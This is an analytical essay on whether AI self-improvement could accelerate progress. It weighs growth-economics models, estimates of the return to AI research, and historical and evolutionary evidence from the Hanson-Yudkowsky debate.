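Economists have a standard equation for this kind of problem. It comes from a 1995 paper by Charles Jones, and Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, build their models of AI research on it:

dA/dt = c L^λ A^φ.

A is the level of technology, for example how much an AI program can do with a given amount of computing power, and dA/dt is how much A rises in a year. L is the amount of research labour, and the constant c sets the overall pace.

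The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much adding researchers speeds up progress. At λ = 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress. At λ = 0.5, they make only 1.41 times as much, because they partly duplicate one another's work. The exponent φ (phi) measures how the existing level of technology, A, affects further progress. At φ = 1, a fixed team can raise A by the same percentage every year. Below 1, the team's percentage gains shrink as A rises, because improvements become harder to find.

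While people do the research, L depends mainly on how many researchers firms and governments hire. If AI does it, L also depends on A, because more efficient software allows the same computers to run more artificial researchers. This is how Yudkowsky's claim about structure enters the equation. In the simplest case L rises in proportion to A, so we can replace L with A and absorb the constant into c:

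dA/dt = c A^(λ + φ).

Dividing by A gives the growth rate, c A^(λ + φ − 1), which rises with A only if λ + φ is greater than 1. When φ is below 1, this is the same as

r = λ / (1 − φ) > 1.

The ratio r is the return to research. Each doubling of A takes 2^(1 − λ − φ) times as long as the last. If λ is 0.5, r is 0.71 when φ is 0.3 and 1.67 when φ is 0.7. The table compares a fixed research team with one that grows in proportion to A, assuming the first doubling takes a year in every case.

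| φ | Research team | Length of each doubling, relative to the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Fixed | 1.62 | 203 years |
| 0.3 | Grows with A | 1.15 | 20.2 years |
| 0.7 | Fixed | 1.23 | 30.3 years |
| 0.7 | Grows with A | 0.87 | 5.8 years |

The loop makes a large difference in both cases. At φ = 0.3 progress still slows down, though less sharply. At φ = 0.7 it speeds up, and the equation reaches infinity after 1 / (1 − 0.87), or about 7.7 years, so something the equation leaves out would have to stop the growth before then. The same structural change can therefore lead to either slowing or accelerating progress, depending on φ, which does not measure whether the change was basic.

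Yudkowsky's chip example corresponds to λ = 1 and φ = 1. The exponents add up to 2, so each doubling takes half as long as the last. His calculation assumes that chips never get harder to improve in percentage terms, which is why φ = 1.

He had argued against Kurzweil that steeply rising difficulty would have kept human engineers from making exponential progress. This would be right if the number of engineers had stayed the same. But when research labour grows at a steady rate, technology can grow steadily too, at r times that rate. With r at 0.71 and a research workforce that doubles every ten years, technology doubles every 14 years for as long as the hiring continues. Exponential progress in the past is therefore compatible with slowing progress after AI takes over.

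Some of his other evidence supports him better. He noted that Intel's investment in successive generations of chips had risen exponentially, but that computing power had doubled faster than the investment. If that investment is a fair measure of research effort, r was above 1 for chips. But the investment includes the cost of building factories and leaves out research by Intel's suppliers and by universities.

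The threshold also depends on whether a laboratory uses its computing power to run more researchers or faster ones, a choice Hanson and Yudkowsky discussed in 2008. Faster researchers get more done without duplicating more work. If their speed rises in proportion to A, the equation becomes dA/dt = c A^(1 + φ), and growth accelerates whenever φ is above zero. With φ at 0.3, each doubling takes 0.81 times as long as the last, compared with 1.15 times when the laboratory made copies. This result holds only if experiments speed up as much as thinking does.

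The equation has no separate term for better-designed minds, so we can only count them as a larger number of ordinary researchers. Yudkowsky objected that a chimpanzee cannot do in four years what a human can do in one.

Returns could also diminish faster than in any of these examples. In a scenario Yudkowsky calls the "intelligence fizzle", an AI that does w units of work on itself gains only log(w). With 1,000 units and natural logarithms, the gain is 6.908. Adding this to the original 1,000 units raises the gain to only 6.915, and further rounds change almost nothing.

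### People, ideas and more people

A loop from technology to researchers and back was already part of growth theory. In 1993, the economist Michael Kremer published "Population Growth and Technological Change", which proposed such a loop for most of human history. In his simplest model, population grows until people have just enough to live on, so better technology supports more people. Each person is equally likely to have a useful idea, so technology improves faster when there are more people. Together these assumptions make the growth rate of the population proportional to its size:

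dP/dt = k P².

In Kremer's model, a population's growth rate is proportional to its size, so if a population of 100 million grows by 0.1% a year, one of a billion grows by 1% a year. The equation is dP/dt = kP², and its solution, P = 1 / (k(C − t)), reaches infinity at time C. The researchers in Yudkowsky's naive chip example follow the same curve, because the speed of their chips, s, obeys ds/dt = s² in suitable units. Kremer had therefore applied the same equation to people whose brains did not change.

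As evidence, he compared regions that rising seas had separated at the end of the last ice age. By about 1500, when Europeans began to reconnect them, the larger regions tended to have denser populations and better technology. He also compared population growth with population size over a million years, although the early population figures are very uncertain.

Kremer's model weakens the claim that a feedback loop sets self-improving AI apart from everything before it, so any argument that AI is different has to rest on something else. The model also gives Yudkowsky some support, since it shows how growth can accelerate for a very long time when a process adds to its own supply of researchers.

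The AI feedback loop may differ from the human one in its speed, since it takes about two decades to raise and educate a researcher but only minutes to copy a program onto a running computer. It may also differ because the human loop weakened when richer families began to have fewer children, so that better technology no longer produced a faster-growing population. The number of AI researchers depends instead on how many computers there are and how efficiently the software uses them. Redesigned minds would be a further difference. Kremer's model treats everyone as equally inventive, so its equation can't test this part of Yudkowsky's case, which relies on the protected level.

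### Tasks that machines cannot do

The equations so far treat research as a single kind of work. In "Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth" (2017), Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones divided work into many tasks, only some of which machines can do. If the tasks are hard to substitute for one another, rapid progress on some of them makes the rest more important, and the tasks that improve most slowly eventually limit overall growth. Economists call this the Baumol effect. Tadepalli explains in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) that this is why the three economists emphasised full automation as the condition for explosive growth.

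Tadepalli applies their model to AI research. A fixed number of people and a fixed stock of computers perform the research tasks, and AI can do a share α of them. The people move to the tasks that AI cannot do. However cheap AI labour becomes, total research effort cannot exceed

L × (1 − α)^(−1/(1 − σ)),

where σ (sigma) measures how easily one task can make up for another. Tadepalli uses a σ of 0.61. When AI can do half the tasks, the limit is about six times what the people could do alone. At 90% it is about 370 times, and at 99% about 130,000 times. AI never automates all research in this model, but the limit can keep rising fast enough to allow an explosion.

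Besides raising the limit, the laboratory needs enough AI labour to approach it. If AI learns new tasks but becomes no more efficient, the laboratory has to spread the same computing power over more work. Tadepalli compares efficiency gains to population growth among artificial researchers. He therefore uses two versions of r, one for efficiency and one for the share of tasks that AI can do, and both must be above 1. Growth eventually depends on the lower of the two.

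Experiments are a different bottleneck, since researchers need computing power to test ideas as well as to run AI assistants. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) examined whether research labour can replace computing power. They too use a σ, but theirs measures how easily these two inputs substitute for each other. Suppose the inputs have equal weights and a laboratory gets 100 times as much research labour but no more computing power. Its effective research effort rises about 30-fold if σ is 2 and tenfold if σ is 1. If σ is 0.5, effort nearly doubles, and no amount of extra labour could more than double it.

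In their model, growth explodes under the following conditions, where γ (gamma) is the weight of computing power in research:

| Substitution | Condition for explosive growth |
|---|---|
| σ above 1 | φ + λ > 1 |
| σ equal to 1 | φ + (1 − γ)λ > 1 |
| σ below 1 | φ > 1 |

Whitfill and Wu consider a φ above 1 fairly implausible, since it would let a fixed number of human researchers cause an explosion without AI.

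Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. When wages rise relative to the price of computing, a firm that can easily substitute computing for labour should buy much more computing per employee. This method gave a σ of 2.58. But larger AI models also need larger experiments, so Whitfill and Wu also counted how many experiments near the size of the latest models each firm could afford. That gave −0.10. σ cannot be negative in their economic model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that labour cannot replace experiments at all.

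We cannot tell from the data which version is right. Whitfill and Wu assumed that each firm's research computing was always a third of its training computing, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that OpenAI used about nine times as much computing for experiments as for final training runs that year. A constant error in this ratio would not affect σ, but a changing ratio could badly distort the second estimate. The first estimate is also fragile, since it fell to 0.89, across the threshold, when Whitfill and Wu calculated computing prices in another way.

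Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* quotes Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress. Epoch knew of no good estimate of how easily one input can replace another in AI research, but pointed out that such substitution is often hard elsewhere in the economy. If it is also hard in AI research, software can drive an acceleration only until computing power runs short, which happens almost immediately in the example with σ at 0.5.

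### Estimates of the return to research

Researchers usually estimate r by dividing the growth rate of a technology by the growth rate of the effort that goes into it. If research effort doubles every year and software efficiency doubles 1.2 times a year, r is 1.2. This works when both rates have been fairly steady.

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson estimated r in 2025 for Forethought, a research organisation, as did Davidson and Thomas Houlden. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill made two estimates for Epoch AI that year, following earlier work there by Ege Erdil and colleagues. Tadepalli collects all of these and adds his own.

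| Estimate | Technology | Central value of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues (2024) | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Eth and Davidson (2025) | Several kinds of software | None given | 1 to 4 |
| Davidson and Houlden (2025) | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill (2025) | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill (2025) | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
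| Tadepalli | Efficiency of running AI models | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

Most of the ranges for r include values both above and below 1. In the simple model, doubling the total research done so far (after allowing for duplication) raises the growth rate by about 85% if r is 1.89 and by 5% if r is 1.07, but lowers it by 11% if r is 0.83.

Tadepalli gets 1.07 by dividing yearly growth in efficiency (0.92) by yearly growth in research staff (0.86), both on a logarithmic scale. For the share of tasks that AI can do, he relies on METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR measures the length of task that a model completes in half of its attempts, where length is the time a skilled person needs. This length has doubled every 131 days since 2023. From the range of task lengths in METR's tests, he calculates that each doubling automates about 60% of the research work that still needs people. He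 attributes a little under half of the trend to better software and the rest to more computing power. This gives a second r of 3.45, so efficiency looks like the tighter limit.

Tadepalli drew values for all the inputs from their plausible ranges 200,000 times, and both conditions for an explosion held in 49% of the draws. He warns that this isn't a probability, because he chose the ranges to cover the published evidence. The outcome depended mostly on how fast efficiency improves. None of the draws with the slowest fifth of efficiency improvements led to an explosion, compared with 85% of those with the fastest fifth. The calculation leaves out shortages of computing power for training and experiments, so it can't answer Whitfill and Wu's question.

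Cunningham and colleagues put r at about 1. They use an estimate that training algorithms become three times as efficient each year, and assume that research effort also triples. But estimates of algorithmic progress range from 1.5-fold a year for small models to tenfold for the whole process of developing a model. Dividing these growth rates by the same growth in effort gives values of r from 0.37 to 2.1. The estimates measure somewhat different things, but whether r is above 1 depends on which one is used.

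All these estimates come from years when people did nearly all the research. Using them to forecast automated research means assuming that machine effort will obey the same equation, an assumption Cunningham and colleagues state openly. This kind of assumption is open to the Lucas critique. If Yudkowsky's objection to Hanson is right, the forecasts may be too low, but a shortage of experiments would make them too high.

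Part of the measured progress may also depend on growing computers. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that new algorithms have helped large models much more than small ones. They illustrate an extreme case with the formula

capability = min(A, T) × T,

where T is the computing power used for training. If T is 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000, but raising A to 1,000 adds nothing. Anyone who measured A's effect while T was also growing would miss this limit. It is also possible that researchers found algorithms suited to large computers because large computers were what they had. If their computing power stopped growing, they might look for different ones.

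### How strong the AI research loop is now

Cunningham and colleagues also try to measure the whole loop, in which better algorithms make AI more capable and more capable AI speeds up the search for better algorithms. For progress to accelerate with a fixed supply of people and computers, three numbers multiplied together must exceed 1:

return to research × effect of AI capability on research effort × effect of algorithms on AI capability.

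They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. They estimate the third number at 6.5, so doubling the efficiency of algorithms adds about 4.5 points to the index. When r is 1, research effort has to double for efficiency to double again. The extra 4.5 points must therefore double research effort, which is an increase of roughly 15% per point.

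There is very little evidence on the second number. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, when AI's effect on engineers' productivity was unclear. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. More recently, Anthropic's engineers reported that AI made them about four times as productive, which is a compound gain of about 9% per point over those 16 points. A gain of 15% per point would have made them more than nine times as productive.

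Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop is probably too weak now to sustain an acceleration but seems to be getting stronger. They think the engineers' estimate of a fourfold gain is too high, and a gain on engineers' own tasks is larger than the gain in research as a whole. The engineers were also describing a different model, Claude Mythos Preview, so their estimate is not quite comparable with the 16 points.

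The conclusion still depends heavily on r. If algorithms improve tenfold a year, r is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7% per point, which the reported 9% would exceed. If they improve 2.5-fold a year, the threshold rises to about 18%. In a note published by METR (2026), two of the researchers describe the calculation as very loose and a first draft, and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. They also avoid using "recursive self-improvement" as a technical term, because some people apply it to any feedback and others only to feedback strong enough to make growth accelerate. Hanson complained of the same confusion in 2008.

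The threshold also assumes that the supply of computers is fixed. But better AI earns more revenue, which pays for more computers, and these help produce better AI. This second loop could cause an acceleration even if the first were too weak to do so, though building data centres takes longer than changing software. An acceleration might also be narrow. AI could become much better at improving algorithms, where it is easy to check whether a change has worked, without becoming much better at most other jobs.

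### Temporary accelerations and delays

In these models, an acceleration need not last. Cunningham and colleagues describe a program with two necessary parts, whose total computation is the sum of what each part uses. Suppose each part uses one unit, and AI can improve only the second. Making the second part 100 times as efficient cuts the total from 2 units to 1.01. Progress is rapid at first, but the total can never fall below 1 unit unless AI also learns to improve the first part.

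*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares AI to a robot that helps pick apples. Tadepalli explains that the robot can reach only up to a certain height, which represents the research tasks AI can do. A new model with a longer reach can quickly produce many improvements and then run out. Measuring its progress during the first few weeks would make the return to research look much higher than it is.

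A model by Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, separates fast progress from progress that amplifies itself. He defines a reproduction number, much like the one for an infectious disease:

R = χa / σ.

Here a is how much a gain in AI's research ability could raise later research productivity, χ (chi) is the fraction of that benefit that survives testing and reaches the next system, and σ measures how quickly further improvements get harder. If a = 2 and σ = 1, then χ = 0.6 gives R = 1.2, so small gains grow from one generation to the next. If χ is only 0.4, R is 0.8 and they fade. Hiring more researchers or buying more computers can make progress faster without changing R, so a steep rise in test scores is not evidence that AI has begun to amplify its own progress. R can also fall back below 1 as the remaining improvements get harder.

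Burtsev's model also includes a delay, τ (tau), between an improvement and the better research system it produces. However much research a laboratory does, small gains cannot grow faster than ln R / τ. With R at 1.5 and a delay of six months, they take at least ten months to double. Doubling every day at the same R would require a delay of about 14 hours or less. This limit can be used to check the weekend takeover that Hanson attributed to Yudkowsky. An AI might manage such a short cycle if it only had to edit its own code, but not if each new version needed months of training.

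Finally, a group of laboratories can pass the threshold when no single one does. Suppose each of two laboratories has an R of 0.7 from its own improvements and gains another 0.4 from the other's. Each laboratory's gains would fade if it worked alone, but together they have an R of 1.1, so their gains grow. Progress would then accelerate across the field without any one machine improving itself fast enough to leave the others behind. This is much closer to what Hanson expected than to what Yudkowsky expected.

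## What earlier transitions in life and economies show

In the growth equations, a new feedback loop can either speed progress up or fade away, depending on numbers that are poorly known. History is another source of evidence, because many such loops have already run for a long time. Ten years before the debate, Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, described the last two million years as a few long periods of steady growth, each over a hundred times faster than the one before.

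### Hanson's growth modes

Hanson calls these periods growth modes. To find them, he needed figures for world product, the value of everything people produce. The economic historian Brad De Long had estimated it back to a million years BC, inferring people's incomes from how fast populations grew. De Long's oldest population figures came from a single source about 40 years old. In a May 2000 revision, Hanson replaced them with newer estimates of about 10,000 people in two million BC and half a million around 750,000 BC. This left him with 54 data points.

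He fitted two models to them. One adds up four exponential curves, each with a constant growth rate, but the growth rate of the sum can still change. If $1,000 grows at 1% a year and a single dollar grows at 10%, the total grows at little more than 1% for the first few decades. After about 81 years, the amount grown from the dollar overtakes the amount grown from the $1,000, and the total's growth rate keeps climbing towards 10%.

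The other model uses three curves and lets each transition be sudden or gradual. It combines an old mode x and a new mode y as

(x^a + y^a)^(1/a).

When a is 1, this is an ordinary sum. The switch to the larger term is abrupt when a is large and very slow when a is near zero. Hanson estimated a at 2.4 for farming and 0.094 for industry. He took this to mean that farming had competed with hunting for land and labour, while industry and farming had helped each other.

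| Growth mode | Doubling time, four curves | Doubling time, three curves | Became dominant, three curves | Speed-up over previous mode, three curves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brain size | 34 million years | 34 million years | 550 million BC | Unknown |
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | 152 times |
| Farming | 860 years | 909 years | 4856 BC | 246 times |
| Unnamed | 58 years | Not in this model | Not in this model | Not in this model |
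| Industry | 15 years | 6.3 years | AD 2020 | 144 times |

Hanson added the brain-size row from fossil evidence to represent growth before humans. He had trouble interpreting the unnamed mode, which seemed to be there only to make the change from farming to industry slow enough, and he preferred the three-curve model. Both models fitted well, with average errors of 1.8% and 1.7%. A single hyperbola, a curve that keeps accelerating until it reaches infinity, had an average error of 10% and reached infinity in 2004, but it had fewer adjustable numbers to help it fit.

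### The forecast of a new mode

Hanson assumed that the next mode would speed growth up about as much as the earlier ones had. Dividing industry's doubling time of 6.3 years by the three past speed-ups gives doubling times of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. With a doubling time of 2.3 weeks, the economy would grow more in six years than it had in the previous two million. The four-curve model gives a range of about 18 days to four years. Hanson (1998) announced a forecast of one month to four years in *Long-Run Growth Trends*. By December 2000, he expected a doubling time measured in days.

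The timing was even vaguer. If industry had lasted for as many doublings of world product as hunting or farming, it would have ended in 1976 or 1996. Using the brain-size mode instead gives 2072, and a different way of counting doublings gives dates from 2067 to 2120.

Hanson checked the models by refitting them to the data up to 1900. The four-curve version forecast that world product would grow 35-fold over the next century, and the actual growth was 37-fold. The three-curve version forecast only 22-fold growth because it put industry's dominance in 2060 instead of 2020, but its doubling time for industry was nearly the same as before. Hanson concluded that his growth rates were more reliable than his dates.

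Growth since then has been slower than either model implies. World product doubled between 2000 and 2019, according to Roodman's *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020). Over those 19 years, Hanson's four-curve model implies an increase of about 2.4 times and his three-curve model about 2.7 times. The comparison is rough because De Long made more than one version of his series. Hanson used the version De Long preferred, while AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* uses one that leaves out an adjustment for the growing variety of goods.

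Yudkowsky also objected that Hanson seemed to forecast a doubling time of about a month whether the next big innovation was a self-improving AI or a series of drugs that each added five IQ points. Yudkowsky found a doubling time of about seven years plausible for the drugs. Hanson replied that his forecast was an average over whatever came next, and that he did not claim every innovation would have the same effect. Such a forecast can be badly wrong about AI even if it is right on average.

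Hanson didn't hold it very firmly either. He gave Yudkowsky odds of between a quarter and a half that the series would fail.

### How much rests on the oldest figures

Growing from 10,000 people to half a million in 1.25 million years takes 5.6 doublings, or one every 221,000 years. This is almost exactly the doubling time that Hanson found for hunting, so two very uncertain population estimates largely determine his hunting growth mode. If there were 100,000 people in two million BC, the same calculation gives a doubling every 540,000 years, and farming would then appear to have sped up growth nearly 600 times instead of 246. The figure of 10,000 comes from a study that concluded only that exponential growth could not be rejected, which is much weaker than finding it.

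In a later blog post, *Testing My Growth Model*, Hanson described the data on animals, foragers and early farmers as "pretty poor", but he saw a way to test the model against archaeology. Many researchers had believed that human behaviour changed suddenly around 50,000 years ago, whereas his model implied a smooth acceleration from about 100,000 years ago to the farming world of 5,000 years ago. He was pleased by reports that hunters had made stone-tipped spears 200,000 years earlier than archaeologists had thought, and that a 20,000-year-old settlement in Jordan had many objects typical of much later sites.

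According to the post, the changes to farming and to industry were about equally smooth. This seems to contradict the paper, in which the first is sharp and the second gradual. The two agree better if we compare each change with the doubling time of the earlier mode of growth. The 95,000 years leading up to farming were about 0.4 of the doubling time under hunting, and the 300 years from 1600 to 1900 were about 0.3 of the doubling time under farming. But if the same change can count as sharp or smooth depending on the yardstick, the model is hard to test against evidence as sparse as a few spear points.

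### Hanson's test of the protected-level theory

In *Eliezer's Meta-Level Determinism* (June 2008), Hanson used the same history to argue against Yudkowsky. He worked out what the past should look like if growth changes pace mainly when something alters the optimiser. Natural selection and human culture should have brought the largest speed-ups, because each introduced a new optimiser. Cells, sex, writing and science should have brought smaller ones, because they only improved an existing optimiser. Other innovations should have mattered less still.

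Hanson first looked at five dramatic events in the fossil record, from the first cells to the first many-celled animals. He judged that perhaps two were improvements to an existing optimiser and that none introduced a new one. He considered human culture far less noticeable than these events. One reader objected that human artefacts are very noticeable, and another that North America's large animals disappeared at roughly the time people arrived. Hanson admitted that the fossil record is too poor to expect a close match, and claimed only that it did not strongly support Yudkowsky's ranking.

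Hanson thought recent growth rates gave a clearer test. The speed-ups that came with humans, farming and industry seemed to be of similar size, but Yudkowsky's ranking implies that the first should be much the largest. In the three-curve model, the growth rate rose by factors of 152, 246 and 144. But the 152 compares the growth of animal brains with the growth of world product, and Hanson cautions in his paper that these are not directly comparable. The test therefore lacks a sound measurement for the arrival of humans, which is the case it most depends on.

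Hanson also thought the theory picked the wrong causes. Writing appeared at roughly the same time as farming, but few people could write, and what they wrote did little for farming. He found it more plausible that farming led to writing, and thought people started to farm once they knew enough about plants and animals to live in one place. Scientific thinking had appeared in many times and places, but wasn't much use by itself. He guessed that industrial growth took off when specialists formed networks, which required a large and dense enough economy. One hint of this, from his earlier paper, is that the number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when world product still took around a century to double.

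These explanations weaken Yudkowsky's case less than they seem to, because a network of specialists changes how a society finds and spreads ideas. If the optimiser is the society rather than the individual brain, then Hanson himself attributes the industrial revolution to a change in the optimiser. In 2013 he attributed all three speed-ups mainly to better ways of sharing innovations. His account therefore conflicts with a narrow theory, in which only changes to the brain count, but fits quite well with a broad one, in which changes to society count too. However, the broad theory gives no special place to a machine that rewrites its own code, which is a problem for Yudkowsky.

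Hanson granted that, other things being equal, innovations closer to the meta level are probably stronger. He doubted this would help an AI much, because the ability to change its own workings would not give it the wisdom to change them usefully.

### Measuring the speed of optimisation

Yudkowsky replied in "Observing Optimization" in November 2008. He praised the attempt to test his view, but thought population and output were poor measures of how quickly a process finds better designs.

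He gave the example of a new kind of wolf that uses 10% more energy and is 20% better at hunting. It would replace the old kind, but if the supply of prey is fixed, the same food supports only about 91% as many wolves. Natural selection would have improved the design while reducing the population. Something similar can happen in human history, where many innovations were deadlier weapons.

Yudkowsky would have measured how long a new adaptation takes to replace an old one after conditions change. He expected sexual reproduction to shorten this time and let species maintain more complex bodies. He would not say whether sex should produce more species or fewer, because it should speed up evolution but also ties individuals together in a shared gene pool, which might keep a population from splitting.

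Biologists have had the same trouble measuring progress. Yudkowsky cited George Williams, whose 1966 book *Adaptation and Natural Selection* attacked the usual measures. A liver fluke's life cycle is far more complex than a frog's, yet few people would call the fluke the more advanced animal. It swims, burrows into a snail, multiplies there in two further forms, swims out, waits on a blade of grass and matures inside a sheep.

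Yudkowsky had not thought of farming as a major innovation before Hanson raised it. In the account he then gave, people worked out that seeds grow into plants and told their children, which did not change how anyone thought. Some regions then went from well-fed hunter-gatherers to a hundred times as many badly fed farmers, each perhaps a slightly worse thinker. Later, farmers grew a surplus, tax collectors took it, and cities full of specialists appeared, where people invented writing.

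In the next post, "Life's Story Continues", he argued that the speed of optimisation depends on the quality of the nearby options, the resources available to search them, and how efficiently the optimiser turns resources into search. An innovation at the object level can have an enormous effect by opening new options. He therefore rejected Hanson's label, saying his view was "nothing as simple as" meta-level determinism. He claimed that if history looks like this without recursion, adding recursion should have a far larger effect.

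Hanson asked why anyone should expect a future meta-level change to cause a speed-up if past speed-ups had no connection with such changes. He also hoped that Yudkowsky had other data to connect his ideas to if he could not connect them to the historical record.

Yudkowsky's account of farming predicts very little until somebody chooses a rule for how population affects the speed of progress and checks it on other cases. Suppose a population grows from one million to 100 million. For natural selection, Yudkowsky guessed that search speeds up with the logarithm of population, which would make it a third faster. If people's ideas arrive in proportion to their numbers, as in Kremer's model, progress becomes 100 times faster. Farming could fit either rule, or anything between them.

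He pointed out that his measure can still be tested in a laboratory. Researchers can change the size of a microbe population and time how quickly new adaptations spread, and Barnett's bacteria showed that a lineage can evolve to adapt faster. But such experiments involve small changes to the optimiser, so they can't show that rewriting all of it would have a much larger effect.

Yudkowsky answered that some questions need stronger evidence than others. Predicting a doubling time would require a close fit to data, but some questions are as easy as whether to expect rabbit fossils in rocks older than the first animals. He thought it was similarly easy to judge whether an AI's improvement would fall in the narrow range that allows a smooth takeoff. That question now looks hard, because several estimates of the return to research lie close to the threshold of 1.

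A commenter on LessWrong's rerun of Hanson's post suggested that the effects of meta-level changes might take a long time to show. A change that adds 1% a year to the pace of progress is barely noticeable after five years but doubles the pace after 70. This is reasonable, but it makes the theory even harder to test, because with a long enough delay somebody could credit any speed-up to any earlier change.

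### The largest living things

Body size is a cruder measure than Yudkowsky wanted, but the researchers who compiled its history had no part in the debate. For *Two-phase increase in the maximum size of life over 3.5 billion years*, Payne, Boyer and colleagues (2009) searched the literature and asked specialists for the largest known fossils from each period. They estimated each organism's volume using simple shapes such as cones and ellipsoids.

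The volume of the largest organisms grew about 10^16-fold over 3.5 billion years. On a logarithmic scale, about three quarters of this increase came in two jumps of about a millionfold each, which together took about a fifth of the time. The first came about 1.9 billion years ago, when eukaryotes, organisms whose cells have a nucleus, first appear in the fossil record. The second lasted from about 600 to 450 million years ago, when multicellular organisms became large.

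Random drift in size does not explain the record. Under drift, the maximum should have grown with the square root of time, quickly at first and then ever more slowly. If the whole increase had followed this pattern over 3.5 billion years, the maximum would have grown less than threefold during the second jump. Payne and colleagues argue that each jump required a new kind of organisation, first the eukaryotic cell and then the many-celled body.

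The table sets these results beside Hanson's list of fossil events and Yudkowsky's comments on them.

| Event | Date on Hanson's list (billion years ago) | Did Yudkowsky see it as a meta-level change? | What happened to maximum size |
|---|---|---|---|
| First cells | 3.8 | A matter of taste | Before the size record begins |
| Thread-like bacteria | 3.5 | No, and unimportant | Near the start of the record |
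| Single-celled eukaryotes | 1.8 | No, and unimportant | Grew about a millionfold at roughly this time |
| Sexual reproduction in eukaryotes | 1.1 | Yes, the standard example | Roughly constant |
| Many-celled animals | 0.6 | No, but it opened up many new designs | Grew about a millionfold |

Maximum size rose sharply at an event that Yudkowsky dismissed with a "meh" but did not change at his best example of a meta-level innovation, which counts against the theory as Hanson stated it. Yudkowsky could reply that larger organisms are not necessarily better designed, since a giant sequoia is not more advanced than a mouse. Human culture would also not show up in this record.

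The jumps also differ from Hanson's growth modes. During the second jump, the maximum volume doubled about every 7.5 million years. Since then, the largest animals have become only about 30 times as large, doubling about every 90 million years. A new kind of body brought a burst of growth followed by a much slower pace, whereas farming and industry seem to have raised the pace lastingly, at least so far.

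In both cases the new structure may have existed long before anything grew large. The oldest definite fossil of a many-celled eukaryote is a red alga from about 1.2 billion years ago, some 600 million years before the second jump began. Chemical traces suggest that eukaryotes could have appeared as much as 800 million years before their first large fossils, although later material may have contaminated the rocks that contain those traces.

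Oxygen rose at about the time of each jump, and Payne and colleagues suspect that a shortage of it had been holding life back. Large animals need a lot of oxygen, and the air seems to have held at least a tenth of today's level by the time they spread. *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life* points out that removing an environmental barrier can explain why an innovation came when it did, but not how the innovation works.

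*Oxygen suppression of macroscopic multicellularity* reports an experiment lasting about 800 generations in which simple many-celled organisms readily evolved larger bodies if they had plenty of oxygen or could not use it at all, but intermediate levels held them back. A small rise in oxygen might therefore have delayed large bodies before a further rise allowed them. *Stagewise oxygenation of the Earth’s atmosphere and oceans* similarly treats oxygen as a limit that loosened in stages rather than a single trigger.

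A forecaster looking only for changes in structure would have expected large many-celled life hundreds of millions of years too early. They would also have needed to track oxygen levels, though these alone would not have shown which organisms could use the oxygen.

### One curve or several modes

Roodman read the economic record in another way. In his model there are no separate modes, and the growth rate rises with the size of the economy:

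growth rate = s × y^B + δ + random shocks.

Here y is world product, s sets the pace, and δ covers losses and gains that do not depend on the economy's size. If B were zero, the economy would grow at a steady rate. Roodman estimated B at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05, using figures since 10,000 BC. At that value, ignoring δ and the shocks, an economy that has doubled in size grows 2^0.55, or 1.46, times as fast as before, so its next doubling takes about two thirds as long. On a suitable graph the whole record lies close to a straight line, and the farming and industrial revolutions appear only as gentle bends in it.

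Like other curves of this kind, this one reaches infinity at a definite date. If the doubling that ended in 2019 took 19 years, the next takes 13 and the one after that 9, and the times keep shrinking so that infinitely many doublings would be complete by around 2060. Roodman's full model puts the median date at 2047. Although he does not believe output will become infinite, he takes the result as a sign that the world economy is less stable than the last two centuries suggest, and that it could either grow enormously or collapse.

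Most of the historical data fall close to the middle of the range that Roodman's model gives for them. He reports two exceptions, the surge of growth in the nineteenth century and the steady growth of recent decades. These two periods have the best data and matter most for a forecast. The model would produce a surprise as large as the nineteenth-century surge, in either direction, only about one time in ten.

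Earlier curves of this type have also predicted poorly. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted one to 2,000 years of population figures and found that it reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026. But birth rates have since fallen by half, and population growth has slowed to about 1% a year.

Suppose that Hanson's growth modes keep coming, that each lasts ten doublings, and that output doubles every 2.3 weeks in the next one. That mode would be over in about five months, and a following mode 144 times faster would be over in about a day. Roodman points out that such a cascade also reaches infinity in a finite time. Hanson expected physical limits to stop it within a few decades.

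Roodman's theoretical work bears more directly on what counts as a basic change. He simulated an economy in which technology, capital, population and skills all feed one another. In one run he started three of these at 0.03117, and in another at 0.03107. The first economy stayed almost still for ages and then grew explosively around 1800, while the second sank into permanent poverty. Both runs used the same equations throughout, so a sudden take-off after a long calm is not in itself evidence that the structure of the process has changed.

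In a third description of the record, *Additive Growth* (Philippon, 2023) argues that productivity, or how much an economy gets out of its workers and equipment, rises by a constant amount each year rather than a constant percentage. If it starts at 100 and gains 2 a year, it grows by 2% at first but by only 1% when it reaches 200. Looking further back, Philippon finds that the yearly gain stayed the same for long periods and increased around 1650, 1830 and 1930. Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive*, add that professional forecasters' predictions also fit this pattern better than exponential growth.

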